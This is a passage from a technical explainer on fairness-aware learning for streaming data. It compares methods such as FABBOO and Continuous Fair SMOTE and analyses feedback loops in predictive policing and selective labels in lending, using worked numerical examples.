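The added cases may also come mostly from one group. In *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023) balanced a bank's marketing records by copying random positive cases. Only 15% of the 11,788 copies came from the disadvantaged group. Their method, FS², adds a clustering step to the resampling to prevent this and processes one case at a time.

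Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, balance groups and outcomes together:

1. Sort recent cases into four sets, one for each combination of group and outcome.
2. If a set falls below a minimum share of the window (24.5% in their tests), create artificial cases from that set until it reaches the minimum.
3. Before training on any case, real or artificial, change its recorded group and see whether the model's prediction changes. If it does, discard the case.
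4. When a detector finds drift, drop the older cases from the window.

After step 2, each group has about as many positives as negatives, so the model is less likely to use group membership to predict the outcome. Step 3 works only if the model uses the group as a feature. A lender that leaves group membership out of its model would never discard a case, even if address or surname were a strong proxy for the group.

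On the Adult dataset, C-SMOTE's predictions had a statistical parity gap of 30.8 points and an equal opportunity gap (the difference in true positive rates) of 12.2 points. Continuous Fair SMOTE reduced these to 20.2 and 3.0, while balanced accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. The remaining statistical parity gap was about as large as the one in the data, which Lammers and colleagues regard as desirable where the difference between groups is justified.

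### Changing the learner

A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. At each leaf it waits until it has enough cases to be confident which feature separates positives from negatives best, then splits on that feature. The usual criterion is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome. In the fairness-aware version, Zhang and Ntoutsi multiply this by a second quantity:

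fairness gain = gap before the split − average gap within the branches after it

The average weights each branch by its number of cases, and all gaps are absolute values. A split on income with an information gain of 0.10 and a fairness gain of 0.02 scores 0.002. A split on savings with gains of 0.06 and 0.10 scores 0.006, so the tree splits on savings.

The rule reduced the gap moderately in tests. On Adult, the gap fell from 22.6 points to 16.3, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%. On the larger census dataset, the gap fell from 6.8 points to 3.2, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The ordinary tree for Adult split first on capital gains, which are higher for men, while the fairness-aware tree split first on age.

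However, a smaller gap within branches does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions. Suppose 80% of people in one neighbourhood would repay and 20% in another, whatever their group, and two thirds of A but only one third of B live in the first. The base rates are then 60% and 40%, as in the lender's case. Splitting on neighbourhood reduces the gap within branches from 20 points to 0, so the split gets the best possible fairness gain under the criterion. Yet a tree that stopped there would redline the second neighbourhood, accepting nobody there and everyone in the first, which means accepting 67% of A and 33% of B.

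Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, added a version for drifting data with a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2021), in *FARF*, put fairness-aware trees into an adaptive random forest. Their forest looks for drift in the gap as well as in accuracy, trains a replacement for any tree that shows it, and switches when the replacement has the smaller gap. It also gives less weight to positive cases from the comparison group:

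weight = usual weight × current gap, if the gap is above 0

With a gap of 12 points, A's good risks would count for 12% of their usual weight, and A's base rate would look like 15% instead of 60%. The correction gets stronger as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 1 point, those good risks would count for only 1% of their usual weight, but at a gap of 0 they would return to full weight, so the forest may swing between overcorrection and no correction. Zhang and colleagues also offer a fixed multiplier, which a lender could set and explain more easily.

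On Adult, the forest had a gap of 8.9 points and an accuracy of 84.2%, compared with 24.2 points and 84.5% for an ordinary adaptive forest. Reducing the weight of the comparison group's positives worked better than copying the protected group's positives, which left a gap of 19.4 points. On the larger census dataset, the gap was only 0.07 points and the accuracy was 94.8%. But about 94% of the people in that dataset are low earners, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be nearly as accurate and have no gap. Zhang and colleagues do not report the true positive rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

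### Moving the threshold

FABBOO (Iosifidis et al., 2021) uses boosting, which trains a series of small trees, each focused on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. FABBOO handles class imbalance and discrimination separately.

To correct for class imbalance, the method keeps a running estimate of the share of positive cases, in which older cases count less. It divides the weight of each positive by twice that share, and the weight of each negative by twice the share of negatives. If 25% of cases are positive, each positive counts 2 times and each negative 0.67 times, so the two classes have equal influence. The main tests used a fading factor of 0.9, which gives the estimate a memory of only about ten cases.

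For discrimination, it works as follows:

1. Compute the cumulative gap after each decision.
2. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, compute B's shortfall in acceptances, which for the lender is 200 × 0.56 − 88 = 24.
3. Take the recent good risks from B that the model wrongly rejected, and rank them by score, highest first.
4. Use the score of the 24th as the new threshold for B.

If the 24th person scored 0.38, everyone from B with a score of at least 0.38 would get a loan, including bad risks. In the lender's first 1,000 cases, the model wrongly rejected only 16 good risks from B, so there is no 24th person. FABBOO instead sets the threshold at the highest score among the 16, which lowers it only slightly, and keeps adjusting it as more cases arrive.

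FABBOO never moves A's threshold, so it cannot raise A's acceptance rate. It also loses somewhat more accuracy than it would by moving both thresholds, as the trade-off curve showed, and it has the legal and practical problems of any group-specific threshold.

### FABBOO's results

Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO on eight real datasets and one synthetic one, using 20 trees and setting the tolerated gap close to zero. For the six datasets without a meaningful time order, they averaged results over ten random shuffles. The table shows three of the nine datasets. Loan contains 21,443 loans in time order, and the police data contain 311,367 New York records, with felony as the positive class. Recall is the true positive rate, and all gaps are cumulative statistical parity gaps between men and women.

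| Method | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: gap (points) | Loan: balanced accuracy | Loan: gap (points) | Police: balanced accuracy | Police: recall | Police: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boosting | 73.9% | 17.8 | 68.7% | 5.6 | 52.2% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| C-SMOTE | 78.1% | 32.4 | 69.2% | 3.6 | 56.2% | 42.7% | −14.8 |
| Fairness-aware tree | 73.1% | 16.8 | 65.6% | −0.3 | 50.1% | 0.4% | −0.1 |
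| Label swapping | 72.9% | 23.7 | 66.8% | 52.1 | 57.0% | 17.4% | 5.9 |
| FABBOO, per batch | 61.6% | 17.0 | 68.2% | −6.4 | 50.1% | 99.9% | 0.0 |
| FABBOO | 76.3% | 0.2 | 66.9% | 3.2 | 62.1% | 51.0% | 0.0 |

On the Adult dataset, FABBOO nearly eliminated the gap and had a higher balanced accuracy than plain boosting. Averaged over all nine datasets, its gap was 0.7 points and its balanced accuracy was 71.1%. C-SMOTE had almost the same balanced accuracy (70.2%), but its average gap was about 13 points.

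FABBOO's result was weaker on Loan, the dataset closest to a lender's situation. Its balanced accuracy was about two points lower than plain boosting's, and a gap of 3.2 points remained. C-SMOTE, which has no fairness correction, had a similar gap and was more accurate than both. Loan has nearly as many positives as negatives, so FABBOO's class weights had little to improve.

Label swapping, which had worked well in 2019, produced a gap of 52 points on Loan, compared with 6 for plain boosting. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute its failures to correcting each batch in isolation. The model was also of a different type from the nearest-neighbour classifier that had done best in the earlier study, and correcting training data does not directly control a model's later decisions.

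### Low scores from useless models

On the police data, the fairness-aware tree predicted "not a felony" for nearly everyone, so it could not treat the two groups very differently. Its gap was almost 0, but it found only 0.4% of the felonies. The per-batch version of FABBOO reached the same score by predicting a felony for almost everyone.

The same thing would happen if the lender approved only a random tenth of the people it normally accepts. It would accept 5.6% of A and 4.4% of B, so the gap would shrink from 12 points to 1.2, although nobody in B would be better off. The acceptance ratio would still be 0.79.

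Overall accuracy often fails to show that a model is useless. About 21% of the police records are felonies, so a model that never predicts a felony is right 79% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it gets every non-felony right and every felony wrong. A model that always predicts a felony also has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and recall distinguishes the two. A report that gives a discrimination score should therefore include balanced accuracy and the recall for each group.

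Iosifidis and colleagues also tested FABBOO without its class weights. The average gap rose only from 0.7 points to about 1, but balanced accuracy fell from 71.1% to 64.5%. The moving threshold therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap, and the class weights account for much of the predictive performance.

### Cumulative or per-batch correction

Iosifidis and colleagues conclude from the per-batch version's results that short-term correction can't prevent discrimination from accumulating. On the Adult dataset, the per-batch version had a gap of 17.0 points, compared with 0.2 for the cumulative version.

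The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The researchers judged every method by the cumulative gap, which only the cumulative versions were built to reduce. They also shuffled Adult, so every batch came from the same population, and a per-batch method that kept each batch near parity would have had a small cumulative gap too. The per-batch method they tested had a balanced accuracy of 61.6% and a recall of 98.7%, which suggests that it adjusted its threshold badly. The researchers mention that its adjustments came late.

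If the gap reverses partway through, as in the ten-month example, cumulative correction keeps lowering B's threshold to make up for the earlier gap. Tests on shuffled data cannot reveal this risk. A lender can reduce it by using a faded score to trigger corrections and reporting the cumulative score separately.

Choosing how many recent cases to use when setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. In simulations with gradual drift, windows of 5,000 or 10,000 cases gave slightly better predictions than windows of 500 to 2,000, but left larger gaps because they still included people from before the change.

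### Later comparisons

Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes*, used naive Bayes, a simple model based on counts of how often each feature occurs with each outcome. When the cumulative gap exceeds a limit, their method moves a small fraction of B's recorded negatives to B's positives, and the same fraction of A's positives to A's negatives. If B starts to do better than A, the method reverses the transfers, whereas FABBOO's threshold can't reverse its correction.

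The size of the fraction determines how quickly the gap closes. On Adult, moving 1% after each case closed the gap almost at once, with a balanced accuracy of 75.1%. Moving 0.1% took about 20,000 cases to close it, with a balanced accuracy of 78.6%. With 0.01%, the gap was still falling at the end of the data. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month would wait about 20 months for the gap to close at the 0.1% setting.

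The method had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% and a gap of −0.3 points on Loan, while FABBOO had 67.9% and 0.9 points. But the same naive Bayes model without correction had a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, so the 10-point advantage came from the choice of model. Results also carry over poorly between papers. Plain boosting had a recall of 98.8% on the police data in this study but 6.0% in the FABBOO paper, although Iosifidis co-wrote both.

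Amarasinghe and colleagues retested FABBOO on six datasets. Its gap was below 1 point on five of them and 2.3 points on the sixth, but it was the least accurate method on all six. On Adult its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary streaming tree. They report only plain accuracy, and on Adult a model that predicted a low income for everyone would score higher than FABBOO on that measure. Their results therefore confirm that FABBOO achieves parity, but we can't tell from them whether its predictions were worse or just more evenly divided between the classes. Their own method, which adjusts how much weight a nearest-neighbour model gives to each feature, was more accurate but left an average gap of 12 points on Adult.

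The most informative comparison is the one by Lammers and colleagues, because it judges each method on several measures at once. They ran FABBOO in two versions, one aimed at equal opportunity and one at statistical parity. These are the results for Adult, with all gaps in points and without their signs:

| Measure | Continuous Fair SMOTE | FABBOO for equal opportunity | FABBOO for statistical parity | Fairness-aware tree |
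|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| Recall | 75.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 47.6% |
| Statistical parity gap | 20.8 | 18.3 | 0.2 | 17.2 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 2.3 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| Predictive equality gap | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Effect of changing the recorded sex | 3.3 | 8.5 | 30.3 | 1.3 |

Each version of FABBOO met its own target but did poorly on the other version's. The statistical parity version left an equal opportunity gap of 18.4 points, probably in women's favour, because parity requires a much lower threshold for the group with fewer high earners. Its predictions also depended heavily on recorded sex alone, as expected with separate thresholds. Continuous Fair SMOTE came close to FABBOO's best equal opportunity result with much less dependence on sex, but it did not improve statistical parity.

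On the larger census dataset, the fairness-aware tree had a statistical parity gap of 2.4 points, compared with 9.1 for Continuous Fair SMOTE. But Continuous Fair SMOTE had the smaller disparity when measured as a ratio, because it predicted a high income for women about 60% as often as for men, compared with about a quarter as often for the tree. The tree's gap was small because it found only 20% of the high earners.

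### What combined scores hide

Tables with six measures are hard to act on, so some researchers combine fairness and performance into one result. Kher and colleagues choose between classifiers using a utility that includes an explicit penalty for the gap. Fairness Bonded Utility, which Wang and colleagues introduced along with FS², sorts methods into five levels. The top level is "win-win", where fairness and performance both improve, and the bottom is "lose-lose", where both get worse. The three levels in between depend on how a method compares with a baseline for the trade-off.

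The level depends on which accuracy measure and which fairness measure are used. On Adult, FABBOO had a smaller gap and higher balanced accuracy than plain boosting, so it would count as a win-win. In the tests by Amarasinghe and colleagues, FABBOO had a smaller gap but lower plain accuracy than a streaming tree, so it would not count as one. The choice of fairness measure matters just as much, since the parity version of FABBOO is the best method in the table above by one measure and nearly the worst by another.

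A level also leaves out the size of a change. A method that reduced the gap by 1 point and one that eliminated it could both be win-wins. The level also wouldn't show that a gap had closed because A's acceptance rate fell. The lender can use such a score to discard methods that are worse on both counts, but needs the separate figures to choose among the rest.

### Weaknesses of the test data

Six of FABBOO's nine datasets are static files in shuffled order. Shuffling spreads any change over time evenly through the stream, so these tests measure how well a method learns from one case at a time and show little about how it handles drift. All ten shuffles contain the same people, so the variation between them understates how much results would differ for new applicants. Lammers and colleagues used only two datasets, both shuffled, because they could find none with real drift, meaningful features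 and a substantial gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues sorted their records by race to imitate drift, which creates a more abrupt change than most lenders would see.

The datasets differ from lending in other ways. Adult records what people earn rather than a decision about them. In the police data, and in two other datasets used in the FABBOO paper, the positive class is bad for the person (a felony, reoffending or a missed payment), so a higher positive rate is not an advantage.

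Papers that use the same dataset can also compare different groups. FABBOO's test on the bank marketing data compares married and single people, and plain boosting had a gap of 3 points between them. Amarasinghe and colleagues group people aged 25 or under with those aged 60 or over and compare them with everyone else, and the gap in the data is 22 points. A method that reaches a gap of 2 points has made a much larger reduction in the second case.

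All these studies assume that each outcome is known before the next update and that decisions have no effect on later data. FABBOO's threshold, for example, depends on which rejected applicants were good risks, and a lender would not know this. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) starts to address late outcomes by proposing a framework for deciding when to oversample under delayed labels and drift.

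### Testing with simulated bias

The amount of bias in real records is rarely known, but testers can set it in a simulation. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulated loan applications from two groups. Members of the privileged group had more wealth on average and were more likely to have a job (90% against 70%). The study then varied two further sources of bias, giving 16 scenarios. It raised the privileged group's qualification scores and lowered the protected group's by 0%, 40%, 50% or 60%, and it set the privileged group's share of applicants to between 50% and 80%.

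In each scenario, one model was trained on all the data at once and another on batches of 100. The comparison covered no correction, two kinds of reweighting, and two kinds of constraint applied during training. For the models trained in batches, a statistical parity constraint ranked first on fairness in 15 of the 16 scenarios, and an equalized odds constraint ranked first in the other. Neither constraint ever ranked first or second on predictive performance. Reweighting usually reduced the gap between groups a little, with little loss of predictive performance.

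Part of the lost performance may come from the model rather than the constraints. The software for the constraints did not work with the streaming tree that the researchers used for the other methods, so they applied the constraints to a different model, which adds new trees after each batch. Counting first and second places also does not show how far apart the methods were.

### Choosing and testing a method

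The evidence supports different methods for different aims. For statistical parity, only a group-specific threshold or a direct adjustment of the model's counts has brought the gap close to 0 on most datasets without making the model useless. For equal opportunity, balancing the four combinations of group and outcome works almost as well as moving the threshold, without requiring a different threshold for each group. A lender that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions can only correct the data or change the learner, and should expect part of a large gap to remain.

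Because results vary so much between datasets, a lender should test the candidates on its own records:

1. Choose the discrimination measure, the tolerance and a minimum recall for each group in advance. State which outcome is favourable and which sign of the gap means that B is worse off.
2. Replay past applications in date order, and release each outcome to the model only on the date when it became known.
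3. Tune each method on the earliest part of the records, then leave the settings fixed. A live stream offers no chance to go back and choose better ones.
4. Include simple alternatives: a frozen model, plain updating, plain updating with thresholds recalculated every month, and a model that rejects everyone. Use the same underlying model for every method where possible.
5. Report both groups' acceptance rates, recall, balanced accuracy, and the cumulative and recent gaps, with intervals. If a method involves chance, give the average over many runs. In the tests by Amarasinghe and colleagues, their method's gap on a law school dataset was 2.2 points in the best of 30 runs and 7.2 on average.
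6. Add simulated bias of known size. Include a scenario with no bias, in which a good method should change very little, and one in which the bias reverses halfway through. Save the labels from before the bias was added, so that accuracy can be measured against the truth.
7. Repeat the test with the outcomes of rejected applicants hidden. A method that works only when it can learn from the people it turned away will not work for a lender.

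## Checking whether past decisions decide which data are collected

The outcomes of rejected applicants are missing because the lender rejected them, so its decisions help to select the data its next model learns from. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on such feedback loops and sorted the loops into five types, according to what a decision changes:

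| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies next | People from B hear about rejections and stop applying |
| Individual | What a person is really like | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | What the records show about a person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | The lender sees repayment only among people it accepted |
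| Outcome | The result itself | A high interest rate makes a risky borrower more likely to default |

The sampling loop and the ML model loop affect which data are collected. Both can leave a group underrepresented in the training data, and the ML model loop can do the same in the test data. There is no ML model loop if every case and its outcome enter the data regardless of the decision, even if the model is retrained on new cases.

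A sampling loop can be hard to notice. If a speech recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it, and the company then has even less of their speech to learn from. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 496 users in one group and 504 in another that was less interested in the recommended item. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers were drawn from each group with probability equal to its current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had 89 members.

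Feedback can also reduce bias. In another of their simulations, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, and the clicks it recorded after each recommendation gradually corrected the error.

### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Some of those records come from residents' reports, and others from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to study what happens when the software learns from discovered crimes. One officer covers two areas, and each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, red for area 1 and black for area 2. Every day follows the same steps:

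1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of area 1's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes there. The model assumes that an officer discovers crime in each area at the true rate, which is a favorable assumption about the police.

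Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The share of red balls then settles down in the long run, but the level at which it settles is random. If the urn starts with n<sub>1</sub> red and n<sub>2</sub> black balls, the final share x follows a beta distribution, in which the probability of x is proportional to

x<sup>n₁ − 1</sup> × (1 − x)<sup>n₂ − 1</sup>

With one ball of each colour, every split of patrols is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, area 1 ends up with 60% of patrols on average, and between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. The starting records determine these odds, even though the areas have the same amount of crime. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the old records determine where the officer collects it.

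Now suppose a visit to area 1 has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to area 2 has an 11% chance. If area 1's current share of balls is x, its expected share of new balls is

0.10x ÷ [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)]

This is 47.6% when x is 50% and 89.1% when x is 90%. It is lower than x for every x between 0 and 1, so new records keep lowering area 1's share. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share tends to 0, so all patrols end up in area 2.

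The proof is for an infinite run, and the drift is very slow when the rates are this close. If both areas start with the same number of records, area 2's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold before area 1 had half as many as area 2. Over a few years, the starting records would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime. The drift is faster if the rates are further apart or if the model discards old records.

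Whether this outcome is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area's share of police should match its share of crime. A department that wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible would do slightly better by sending every patrol to area 2 (11 crimes per 100 visits) than by splitting patrols in proportion to crime (10.5). But its records would make it look as if area 1 had almost no crime.

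### Why residents' reports only weaken the effect

Residents report crimes from both areas, no matter which area the officer visits that day. These reports keep adding red balls, so area 1's share can't fall to 0. But the discovered crimes still come disproportionately from the area with more patrols, which pulls area 1's share below its correct level.

Let λ be area 1's true share of crime, here 0.10 ÷ 0.21 = 0.476, and let

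κ = (weight of reports × sum of the crime rates) ÷ (weight of discoveries × difference between them)

Area 1's long-run share is then

(1 + κ) ÷ 2 − √[((1 + κ) ÷ 2)² − κλ]

With equal weights, κ = 0.105 ÷ 0.005 = 21, and the share is 11 − √111 = 46.4%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight of residents' reports | Weight of discovered crimes | Area 1's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
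| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 48% |

When the crime rates are this close, even a modest weight on reports removes most of the error. The error is larger when the rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, area 1 gets 27% of patrols instead of 33%. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small when crime rates are similar, but software that directs patrols is useful mainly when they differ.

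### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes before the model learns from them. After a discovery, a second ball is drawn from the urn, and the new record goes in only if the second ball has the other colour. A crime discovered in area 1 therefore enters the data with probability 1 − x, and one discovered in area 2 with probability x. The expected additions per day are

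- area 1: x × 0.10 × (1 − x)
- area 2: (1 − x) × 0.11 × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both expressions, so new records arrive in the ratio 0.10 to 0.11 regardless of where the officer has been going. Area 1's share tends to 0.10 ÷ 0.21, or about 48%.

Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate but area 1 gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer discovers about 90 crimes there and 10 in area 2. Dropping 90% of the records from area 1 and 10% of those from area 2 leaves 9 from each, but the department then throws away 82 of its 100 records. It could instead keep them all and divide each count by the area's share of patrols, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Neither method works for an area that gets no patrols.

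The team tested the remedy with data from Oakland, California, where a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016) had shown that the PredPol software would repeatedly send police to the same neighbourhoods. The region with the most recorded drug crime had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen region had 7. Estimates of drug use suggested that the second region should have had 39% of the pair's incidents instead of 1%. In 1,000 runs of the urn model, each covering 1,000 days, all patrols ended up going to the first region when the model learned only from discovered crimes. With the remedy, patrols moved close to the split that the drug-use estimates implied.

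The team also tested PredPol itself, which assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Without filtering, its split of patrols varied wildly across 300 simulated years. When they filtered the discovered crimes before passing them to PredPol, the split was still noisy but centred on the correct ratio. A police department could apply this filter without access to the vendor's code. When the data also include residents' reports, the filter applies only to the crimes that officers discover.

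The remedy corrects for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them. If officers search more people per visit in one area, they will discover more crime there even if the true crime rate is the same, and the filtered data will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy might fail when discovered and reported crimes don't track the true rates.

### A simulation of Baltimore

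*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 1, 2019. It compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recent crimes are densest. One version used a month of records and the other a year.

On each simulated day:

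1. The algorithm places 40 or 400 officers using the records it has.
2. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each real crime there, so k officers together detect it with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>k</sup>.
3. The detected crimes enter the records. In half of the settings, residents also report each crime with a probability of 40%.

The team tested every algorithm in eight settings, which combined two sets of crimes (all crimes or aggravated assaults alone), two numbers of officers and two reporting rates. They ran each setting 20 times. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes detected. The racial gap was the difference between majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods, either in their average share of police or in their share of police relative to their share of crime. A separate measure showed how unequally police were spread across individual neighbourhoods.

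Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate algorithm in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. But its advantage tended to shrink:

| Number of settings, out of eight | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fell over time | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Spread across neighbourhoods became more unequal | 8 | 6 | 3 |
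| Racial gap in police share grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |

By the last day, the one-year version of hot spots policing was the most accurate in six settings. The average over 300 days would therefore favour PredPol, but the trend would be less favourable. Replacing PredPol with the older method would not remove the problem, because all three algorithms showed signs of a feedback loop.

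The results differ from the urn model in two ways. First, one area's advantage grows steadily in the urn in the long run, whereas the racial gap in Baltimore sometimes narrowed and could then widen again. When it narrowed, police were usually moving towards the neighbourhoods that had fewer police at the start, so the gap was shrinking before reversing. Second, the direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes.

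It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the feedback loop. The algorithms did not keep receiving complete crime records in any setting, so there was no comparison without feedback, and the places where crime happened also changed during the year. The algorithms started with complete records and received only partial ones afterwards, which may partly explain why the version with a year of data changed most slowly.

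The simulation also treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that occurred, and assumes that police don't deter crime and that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá in which districts with lower reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had. Using residents' reports can therefore reduce one bias but add another when reporting rates differ.

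### How an early mistake about borrowers persists

A lender faces a more extreme version of the patrol problem. Police can receive reports from places they don't visit, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 30 of the 200 applicants from B are self-employed, and 20 of those 30 would repay. The lender starts by lending to five of them, and three happen to default. Its model now estimates that 40% of such applicants repay, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it rejects all of them from then on. The lender then gets no new repayment records for self-employed applicants from B, so the estimate stays at 40%.

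The opposite mistake, accepting applicants who mostly won't repay, produces the data needed to correct it. If three of the first five applicants in a set repay but only a third of the whole set would, the lender keeps lending and soon sees the defaults. Selective labels therefore let mistaken rejections last much longer than mistaken acceptances.

Such mistakes are more likely for small groups. If two thirds of applicants would repay, there is a 21% chance that fewer than half of the first five do. If the lender had made 20 early loans to similar people in A, the chance would be 4%. A model that ignored group membership could use A's records to correct its estimate for B, if self-employed people in the two groups repay at similar rates.

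The mistake also affects the equal opportunity gap. B has 80 good risks, of whom 20 are self-employed. If the lender accepts 80% of the other 60, it accepts 48 of the 80, so B's true positive rate is 60%. A's is 80%, so the true gap is 20 points. But the measured gap among people with known outcomes is still 0, as explained earlier. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that parity in accuracy or base rates among accepted people doesn't guarantee the same parity among all applicants either.

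### Filling in the missing outcomes

One response is imputation, which fills in missing outcomes with predictions, as Prati and de Faria's method does for late ones. In the example, the lender would count 40% of the 30 self-employed applicants as good risks, or 12 instead of 20. If its estimate for everyone else were right, it would count 72 good risks in B and measure a true positive rate of 48 ÷ 72 = 67%. The error that caused the rejections would also shrink the measured gap by a third, from 20 points to 13.

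Valdrighi and colleagues give a general formula for this distortion:

measured true positive rate = true rate × [1 − (rejection rate × average prediction error) ÷ base rate after imputation]

The prediction error is the average predicted outcome minus the average actual outcome among rejected people. In group B, 32 rejected people were good risks but the model predicted 24, so the rejection rate times the error is (24 − 32) ÷ 200 = −0.04. The base rate after imputation is 0.36, so the formula gives 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67.

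An algorithm that tries to minimise the measured gap could therefore succeed by making worse predictions about rejected people. The researchers show that keeping both the measured gap and the distortion from imputation below half the tolerance is enough to rule this out for accuracy or base rates. Equal opportunity needs stricter limits. The lender can't observe the distortion, so it has to estimate it from people it has accepted.

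### Reweighting and random acceptance

Reweighting uses accepted applicants to represent similar applicants whom the lender rejected. If the lender accepts a fifth of self-employed applicants at random, each one it accepts counts five times. Suppose 30 self-employed people apply and 20 of them would repay. The lender makes six loans, and about four borrowers repay. Counting each of those borrowers five times gives about 20, the correct number.

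Weighting accepted people by the inverse of their chance of acceptance works only where that chance is above zero, a condition that statisticians call overlap. A lender with a fixed threshold violates it for everyone below the threshold. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce the problem by using the chance that any earlier version of the model would have accepted the person. A lender that once used a threshold of 0.4 and now uses 0.5 can learn from its older loans about applicants who score between the two, as long as people with those scores still repay at the same rate. When the chance of acceptance is very small, a few people get huge weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

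To create overlap, the lender has to accept some applicants its model would reject. Researchers call this exploration. Valdrighi and colleagues cite Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), who argued that a decision-maker who does not explore may settle on a worse policy.

Exploring among all rejected applicants is expensive. If the lender accepted 5% of the 464 people it rejected, it would make about 23 loans, of which about 18 would default. If a default cost as much as a repaid loan earns, these loans would reduce the lender's profit by about 3%. If a default cost four times as much, they would use up two thirds of the profit. The lender would also learn little about B, since only about one of the 23 borrowers would be a good risk from B.

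Exploring where the model has few records costs the lender much less. If the lender accepts six self-employed applicants from B and four repay, as expected, its recorded repayment rate for such applicants becomes 6 of 11, or 55%, which puts them back above the threshold.

The lender loses money on the extra defaults that exploration causes, and may pass some of the loss on to other customers through higher rates. Borrowers who default are left with debts and damaged credit records, from loans the lender had reason to think were too risky for them. Two people with the same prospects can get different decisions by lottery. Without exploration, the lender keeps rejecting some people who would have repaid, and this harm is less visible because nobody records how they would have handled a loan. Smaller exploratory loans can reduce the harm from exploration, but they show less about how borrowers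 would handle larger ones.

### Results on long-term fairness with selective labels

Valdrighi and colleagues combined these ideas in the SELLF method. It trains one model to make decisions and another to predict missing outcomes, reweights the accepted cases, and penalises decision rules that separate accepted people too sharply from rejected ones. They simulated a lending market in which applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10 that rose by a point after repayment and fell by a point after default. A default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. They started every method with 1,000 units of money and measured fairness by the equal opportunity gap.

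| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three methods with fairness limits that ignore missing outcomes | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness limit with access to every true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, rejecting everyone with an acceptance chance below 25% | 5 points | 1,326 |

The three methods in the second row closed little or none of the gap, because they measured it among accepted people, where it is always 0. SELLF nearly closed it, but earned about 60% less (246 units instead of 625). The last row shows that a lender may not have to give everyone a chance of acceptance, even though the proofs require overlap.

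In a simulation based on school admissions, where the aim was to equalise qualification between groups, no method kept the gap within the limit of 5 points. The gap was 12 points for both SELLF and the method with access to every outcome. Initial differences between students limited both methods.

In these tests, the researchers based the initial population on real data but invented the rules for how it changed. They trained each method for 500,000 steps, which a lender could not do on real applicants. They acknowledge that learning through live decisions may not be feasible when the stakes are high, and propose adapting the method to historical records.

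### When decisions become training labels

A model can also learn directly from its own decisions. This happens if a lender records every rejected applicant as having defaulted, or if a company uses an old model to label the data for a new one. The labels that fill in for missing outcomes then look like observed outcomes.

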